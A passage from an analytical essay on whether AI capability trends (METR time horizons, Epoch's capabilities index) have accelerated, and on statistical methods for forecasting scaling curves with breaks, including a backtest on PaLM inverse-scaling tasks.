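This does not account for the acceleration. Horizons grew relatively slowly from early 2023 to late 2024, while the best models were in the easy range, and grew faster once the models reached the harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost coincide with METR's published horizons, so the plot would have nearly the same shape without the unit of time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

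### Overlapping measures

Agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, contributes to both the ECI and the maths index. The same few models also set the records on several measures, so an unusually good o3 or GPT-5 would raise all of them together. The ECI may also increasingly measure what reasoning models do best, if the tests added since 2024 mostly involve maths, coding and multi-step reasoning.

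METR's tasks are the most separate, since METR wrote and timed its own. But they mostly involve software, and Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures all concentrate on programming and maths. These fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, because their answers are easy to check automatically. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

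### A split chosen after the fact

Epoch AI proposed a separate line for reasoning models when it already knew about them, but a forecaster in June 2024, when the ECI evaluation begins, could not have drawn that line because nobody had released a reasoning model. The split also does not isolate the cause. Every record on the ECI from September 2024 to the end of 2025 belongs to a reasoning model, so splitting the record data by type is the same as splitting it by date. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer around then.

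Later models without long reasoning provide a better check. A line fitted to the nine records before September 2024 predicts 136.7 points for February 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that month, scored 137.2. For April 2025 the line predicts 137.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released that month, scored 137.4. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct scored 145.3 in September 2025, above the predicted 141.4, but the interval for its score, 139.5 to 152.5, includes the prediction.

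Non-reasoning models largely stayed on the old trend while reasoning models moved above it, which supports the split even though Epoch AI chose it in hindsight. Part of the gap may exist because developers had moved their effort to reasoning models.

### One break, several, or continuous acceleration

METR's series at first seems to show progress accelerating continuously, whereas a single break in 2024 would leave the rate of progress constant afterwards. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

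But each yearly figure depends on a handful of models, and METR has changed its tasks over time. Later results from 2025 suggest a steady rate. In the METR data published by Epoch AI, the horizon was 91 minutes for o3 in April and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. That is 1.66 doublings in 222 days, or one every 134 days, almost exactly the rate Greenblatt gave in August. This is only a rough check, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

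METR updated its time horizon series in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Strictly exponential improvement means a constant doubling time, but the news summary isn't detailed enough to rule out a gradual acceleration.

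Errors in timing the tasks are unlikely to explain the overall trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but one that grows with task length would change the slope. The re-analysis could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by recruiting stronger engineers for the harder tasks.

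The newest points are often the least certain, which makes a recent break hard to detect. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than a year of progress at recent rates. The model had nearly exhausted METR's older tasks, few of which were long enough to measure it well. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help narrow such intervals.

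ECI scores show no sign of continuous acceleration between the first reasoning models and the end of 2025. The record score rose by 10.3 points in the seven months from o1-mini to o3, then by 7.2 in the seven months from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 3.1-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of 4.9, so the rate could have risen, fallen or stayed constant.

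Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, raised the question of whether a second break had occurred. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that outside estimates put the model on the existing ECI trend, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores, so the disagreement may come from converting one scale to the other. Todd thought a single model was too little evidence to settle the question, and suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors or might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount.

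Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz adds that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate, could account for the public models alone but not for the unreleased ones.

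This is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up again. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also concerns one company, whose pace can change without a matching change across the field.

A single break in 2024 is therefore enough to describe the public ECI data up to the end of 2025, but probably not Anthropic's progress since then. A rate that doubles in 2024 and again in late 2025 could reflect two breaks or a steady acceleration, and these series have too few models to tell which. The evidence for any acceleration is strongest on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

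## Forecasting when the trend may turn

A test for a break uses scores that researchers have already collected, while a forecast concerns a model that nobody has tested yet. The trend may still turn at the next model size even if the test finds no break. If the test does find one, forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give the data from before it. Econometricians have mostly worked on this problem, and their methods can reduce the forecast errors caused by a past break but cannot predict a new one.

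### When old data still help

Suppose a researcher has scores for six models, each with a noise standard deviation of 4 points. True performance is level except for a jump between the fourth and fifth models. To forecast the seventh model's score, the researcher could average only the last two scores. That forecast is unbiased but noisy. Averaging all six scores reduces the noise but biases the forecast towards the old level.

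The expected squared error of the forecast includes both effects:

MSE = σ² + (B × P)² + σ² × S

Here σ is the noise in one score, B is the size of the jump, P is the total weight on scores from before the jump, and S is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the noise in the seventh score, which no method can avoid. For a 4-point jump, using the last two scores gives 16 + 0 + 8 = 24, and using all six gives 16 + 7.1 + 2.7 = 25.8.

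The table adds two other methods. "Averaged windows" makes five forecasts, which are the averages of the last two, three, four, five and six scores, and averages them. "Ideal weights" minimise the error, but the researcher would have to know the size and location of the jump to calculate them.

| Size of the jump | All six scores | Last two only | Averaged windows | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
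| 2 points | 20.4 | 24.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| 4 points | 25.8 | 24.0 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| 8 points | 47.1 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 23.2 |

Using all six scores gives a better forecast than using only the last two if the true jump is smaller than 3.5 points, which is exactly one standard error of the estimated jump. A significance test at the 5% level requires a measured jump of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points. If the true jump is 4 points, dropping the first four scores would improve the forecast slightly, but the test would detect the jump only 21% of the time.

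The same trade-off applies to slopes. Suppose three models are equally spaced and the slope changes at the middle one. Extending a line through the last two by one step gives an unbiased forecast with an expected squared error of 6σ², or 96 when σ is 4 points. Extending a line fitted to all three gives an expected squared error of 53 plus four ninths of the squared change in slope. Including the oldest model therefore reduces the expected squared error if the slope changed by less than 9.8 points per step.

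### Choosing a window or weights

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that data from before a break are most useful when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise was lower before it. They compare several ways of choosing the estimation window, the data used to fit the forecasting formula. One uses only the data after the estimated break. Another uses the estimated size of the break to calculate how much older data to include. Cross-validation holds back the latest observations and picks the starting point that forecasts them best. Pooling averages the forecasts from many starting points.

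No method was best in every case in their simulations, which used series of 100 to 200 observations. When there was no break, using all the data was best, and cross-validation and pooling were 2% or 3% less accurate if they did not first test for a break. Pooling did particularly well after one kind of small break. After large breaks, estimating the break date first worked better. Calculating how much older data to keep was generally slightly worse than dropping all of it, because the calculation relied on estimates that were too poor. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the average estimated date was observation 62.

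These methods need more models than most families have. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window of at least two or three times the number of fitted parameters, so a straight line needs four to six models. A typical scaling curve therefore has only one or two possible windows and no models to hold out for cross-validation.

A forecaster can keep every observation and give the older ones less weight, instead of choosing a window. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the ideal weights used in the table above. With a single jump, each score after the jump gets 1 + m(B/σ)² times the weight of each score before the jump, where m is the number of earlier scores. With four earlier scores and a 4-point jump, the ratio is 5 to 1.

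They also derive weights for a forecaster who does not know when the break happened, by averaging over all possible break dates. For six scores, from oldest to newest, their formula gives about 3%, 7%, 12%, 18%, 30% and 30%. The averaged windows in the table imply almost the same weights (3%, 7%, 12%, 19%, 29% and 29%), so the simpler method loses very little here.

When Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine countries, methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. Weighting observations in a way that didn't require a break date gave the largest improvement over weighting them equally. This is encouraging for short scaling curves, where the location of a break is usually uncertain. But they derived these weights for explanatory variables without a trend, and model size has a trend by design.

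A forecaster could also average the forecasts of different formulas. Simple averages often beat averages with estimated weights, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) gives several reasons. Estimating the weights adds error, a break can make the old data misleading about which formula is best, and analysts have often already removed the bad formulas. Adding a poor formula can still ruin a simple average. Three to six models provide too little data to estimate weights, so the choice of formulas matters more.

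### Corrections, differences and regimes

Intercept correction assumes that the latest error will persist. If a fitted line is 5 points too high at the largest model, the forecaster subtracts 5 points from the next prediction. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) describes the common version, from Michael Clements and David Hendry, as adding the last available error to every later forecast. The reasoning is that this error may be evidence of a shift in level.

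Liu and Vasnev test a partial correction for forecasts whose errors tend to persist. In a classic example using monthly airline traffic in 1953, adding half of the previous error to a combined forecast cut its mean squared error from 150 to 103. In their data on economic forecasters, the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. A ninefold jump in training compute may also be a long way to forecast, so an error at one model size may not persist at the next.

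Differenced forecasts, which Clements and Hendry also studied, predict changes instead of levels. The simplest predicts no change, so it repeats the last score. Another extends the last slope by predicting the same change again. Both adapt quickly after a break because they ignore older data, but extending the slope is much noisier. With equally spaced models, repeating the last score has an expected squared error of 2σ² plus the square of the true change per step, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. Extending the slope has an expected squared error of 6σ², so it is better only if the true change per step is larger than 2σ.

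Regime-switching models treat a series as alternating between states, such as rising and falling, with some probability of switching at each step. Unlike the other remedies, they can give a probability that the trend will turn next. But estimating that probability requires many switches, and a curve with four models can change direction at most twice.

Pooling many tasks provides more switches. Of the ten PaLM tasks scored by accuracy, five fell between 8B and 62B, and four of these then rose, counting the 0.7-point gain on Into the Unknown. Of the other five, four rose both times and one, Pattern Matching Suppression, stayed at zero. With four turns in five tasks, the 95% interval for the probability of a turn is wide, from 28% to 99%, even if the tasks are treated as independent, which they are not.

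Forecast-breakdown tests check whether a formula has started to predict badly. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's version compares errors on new data with errors on the data used for fitting, and Casini and Perron's review covers tests of this type. These tests are useful for monitoring a long series of forecasts. A line fitted to two models passes through both points exactly, so any error on the third looks like a breakdown. With a few more models, the comparison still depends on one or two new errors. A breakdown also would not show which way the curve will go next.

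With three to six models, the practical remedies are those that require little or no estimation, such as repeating the last score, correcting the intercept and taking simple averages.

### A backtest on PaLM

A backtest forecasts a known result using only earlier data. This one predicts PaLM 540B's accuracy from the scores that Wei and colleagues published for the 1B, 8B and 62B models, much like one round of Epoch AI's expanding-window evaluation. The calculations are new. They use the logarithm of training compute as the measure of scale and limit forecasts to between 0% and 100%.

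Two tasks show how the methods differ. The misses, in percentage points, are in brackets.

| | Negation QA | Hindsight Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at 1B, 8B and 62B | 43.7, 46.3, 29.0 | 46.7, 20.0, 44.8 |
| Repeat the last score | 29.0 (11.0) | 44.8 (43.5) |
| Extend the last slope | 10.8 (29.2) | 70.9 (17.4) |
| Line through all three | 31.4 (8.6) | 30.8 (57.5) |
| Actual score at 540B | 40.0 | 88.3 |

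The last step in log compute is 1.05 times as long as the one before, so extending the slope on Negation QA forecasts a score of 29.0 − 1.05 × 17.3 = 10.8. This predicted a further fall just before the curve turned upward. Hindsight Neglect had already turned at 8B, so its last slope was useful and its 1B score was misleading.

The next table gives the average miss over all ten tasks. The combined forecast is a simple average of the last score, the last slope and the line.

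| Forecast | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 18.1 |
| Extend the last slope | 18.9 |
| Combined forecast | 19.1 |
| Line through all three, with intercept correction | 21.4 |
| Predict 50% for every task | 23.6 |
| Line through all three | 25.0 |

None of these forecasts is good, and a line through all three models' scores does worse than always predicting 50%. Much of the line's poor performance comes from Modus Tollens, which it misses by 68 points. Without that task, the line misses by 20.2 points on average, compared with 18.0 for using the last score as the forecast.

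The last score's 0.9-point advantage over the last slope has a standard error of about 4 points, so the two methods perform about equally well. An earlier round, which predicted the 62B scores from the two smaller models, gave a similar result. The last score missed by about 14 points on average, and the last slope by about 16.

The contest organisers selected these tasks for odd scaling, which makes them a hard test. Extending a slope should work much better on ordinary tasks that improve steadily. The ten misses also all involve the same 540B model, so if its training run went unusually well, every method that predicted low scores would look worse than it is.

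### Networks that learn to extrapolate

Newer methods learn from many curves how a curve usually continues. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial curves of error against scale and trained a neural network to predict the later part of each from the earlier part. Some curves only fell, some fell at changing rates, and some fell, rose and fell again. The network forecasts a real curve in one pass, as a probability distribution instead of a single value.

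Its typical error was 2.7% on the 192 language-model curves and 3.4% on the 16 double-descent curves, compared with 4% and 5% for the best formula on each. When the artificial training curves had no breaks, the error on double descent was 7.1%. Adding breaks reduced it to 5.1%, and adding rising sections reduced it to 3.3%.

However, the network cannot predict the first turn, from falling to rising error. Lee and colleagues considered this too hard to predict from a single falling section, so they never trained the network to do it. When error is already rising, they assume that it will eventually fall again, and so that inverse scaling always ends in recovery. That assumption would have helped on most of the PaLM curves where performance was falling at 62B, but not on Redefine, where performance kept falling. The network's good results also come mainly from curves that vary the amount of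 training data, not model size.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead used real training runs. They trained a network called NeuNeu on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 DataDecide runs tested on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes as input the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens in a held-out text. It then predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%.

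NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that predicts accuracy from average loss, even though the logistic curve was given the true future loss. A version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities achieved roughly 90% of the improvement, so most of it came from learning the typical shapes of accuracy curves. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. Hu and colleagues did not compare NeuNeu with a forecast that repeats the last observed accuracy, which was the hardest simple forecast to beat on the PaLM tasks.

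NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true accuracies, close to the target. But this is an average over many tasks and checkpoints, most of which probably did not involve a turn, so the intervals could still miss most reversals. Calculating coverage separately for curves that changed direction would test this.

The larger limitation is that NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun, so it could help someone decide whether to stop a large run but not whether to start one. It was trained on data from models of up to 1B parameters and worked on models of up to 12B, but it needed the first fifth of each run. For PaLM 540B, a fifth of the run would have taken about 506 zettaFLOPs, more than all of PaLM 62B's training.

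### Splitting questions by difficulty

Opposite trends on easy and hard questions can hide a coming turn in the overall score. Suppose accuracy on the hard half of a test goes from 20% to 25% to 30%, while accuracy on the easy half goes from 70% to 65% to 60%. The overall score is 45% each time. If the easy half then stops falling while the hard half keeps improving, the overall score starts to rise, which could not have been predicted from the earlier overall scores alone.

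Wu and Lo built a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on this pattern:

1. Take only the models below the scale at which overall accuracy starts to rise sharply.
2. Sort the questions into three equal groups by how well those models do on them, using a continuous score based on the probability of the right answer.
3. Fit a quadratic to the hard group's scores and a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's.
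4. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
5. Convert the result to accuracy, using the relation between the two measures in the smaller models.

The method was tested on MMLU, an arithmetic test and questions in Persian, using results from 56 models in all. It predicted the sharp rise better than the usual baseline, which fits an S-shaped curve to overall accuracy.

This is good evidence that the split contains useful information, but weaker evidence that the method can forecast a turn. Wu and Lo chose the cut-off scale by hand after seeing where accuracy rose. A forecaster would not know whether the largest available model was just below that point or far from it. They also chose the two polynomials to match shapes they had already observed. A fifth-degree polynomial has six coefficients, so it would pass exactly through the scores of six models and could take almost any value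 for larger models.

Regression to the mean could also contribute. The hard questions are those the smaller models did badly on, so larger models should do somewhat better on them even without a real turn. Sorting the questions with half of the smaller models and fitting the curves to the other half would remove much of this bias. A forecaster with only a few models could still plot the easy and hard questions separately and widen the forecast if the trends run in opposite directions.

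### Stating the forecast

Forecasts can be very uncertain even if the curve never turns. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) re-examined four published sets of scaling results using a standard formula in which loss can only fall. For each set, they looked for other fits of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the one found by the usual procedure, then extended these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. The fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of this spread arose because the usual procedure had not found the best fit. But in a simulated example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

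A forecast should therefore give a range, and if the trend might turn, the range has to include the scores a turn would produce. For example, PaLM's scores on Redefine fell from 71.5 to 64.7, 56.7 and 44.1, and we might want to forecast the score of a hypothetical PaLM model with about nine times the compute of the 540B model.

The five PaLM tasks that were falling at 62B offer a rough guide. Their next changes were +33.1, +11.0, +9.2, +0.7 and −12.6 points. If a change of up to 4 points counts as level, three rose, one stayed level and one fell. Adding one to each count, so that no outcome gets a probability of zero, gives these forecasts for Redefine:

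| Outcome | Score of the next model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery (the curve becomes U-shaped) | Above 48.1% | 50% |
| Plateau | 40.1% to 48.1% | 25% |
| Continued inverse scaling | Below 40.1% | 25% |

Applying the smallest and largest of the five changes to the last score gives a range of 31.5% to 77.2%. This is a 67% interval for the next score if the next change is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of six. Extending the last slope would have given a single forecast of about 32%, near the bottom of that range.

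These probabilities are only a starting point. All five changes depend on the same 540B model, and one of them comes from Redefine. Redefine is the only task whose score fell at every step, which is a reason to raise the probability of a further fall. Results from another model family would be more useful for adjusting the probabilities than another formula fitted to the same four scores.

The forecast should also include a model size large enough to test whether performance is still falling or has started to recover. On Redefine, the difference between two scores of around 44% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, if the seed standard deviation is 2 points at each size. For an 80% chance of detecting a continued fall, the true drop has to be about 8.6 points. At the latest rate of decline, a drop that large would take 4.4 times the compute of PaLM 540B, or a model of about 2.4 trillion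 parameters trained on the same 780 billion tokens. A score below 38.4% would then be significant evidence that performance was still falling, and a score above 49.8% would be significant evidence of a recovery. A score between those two values would leave the direction uncertain.
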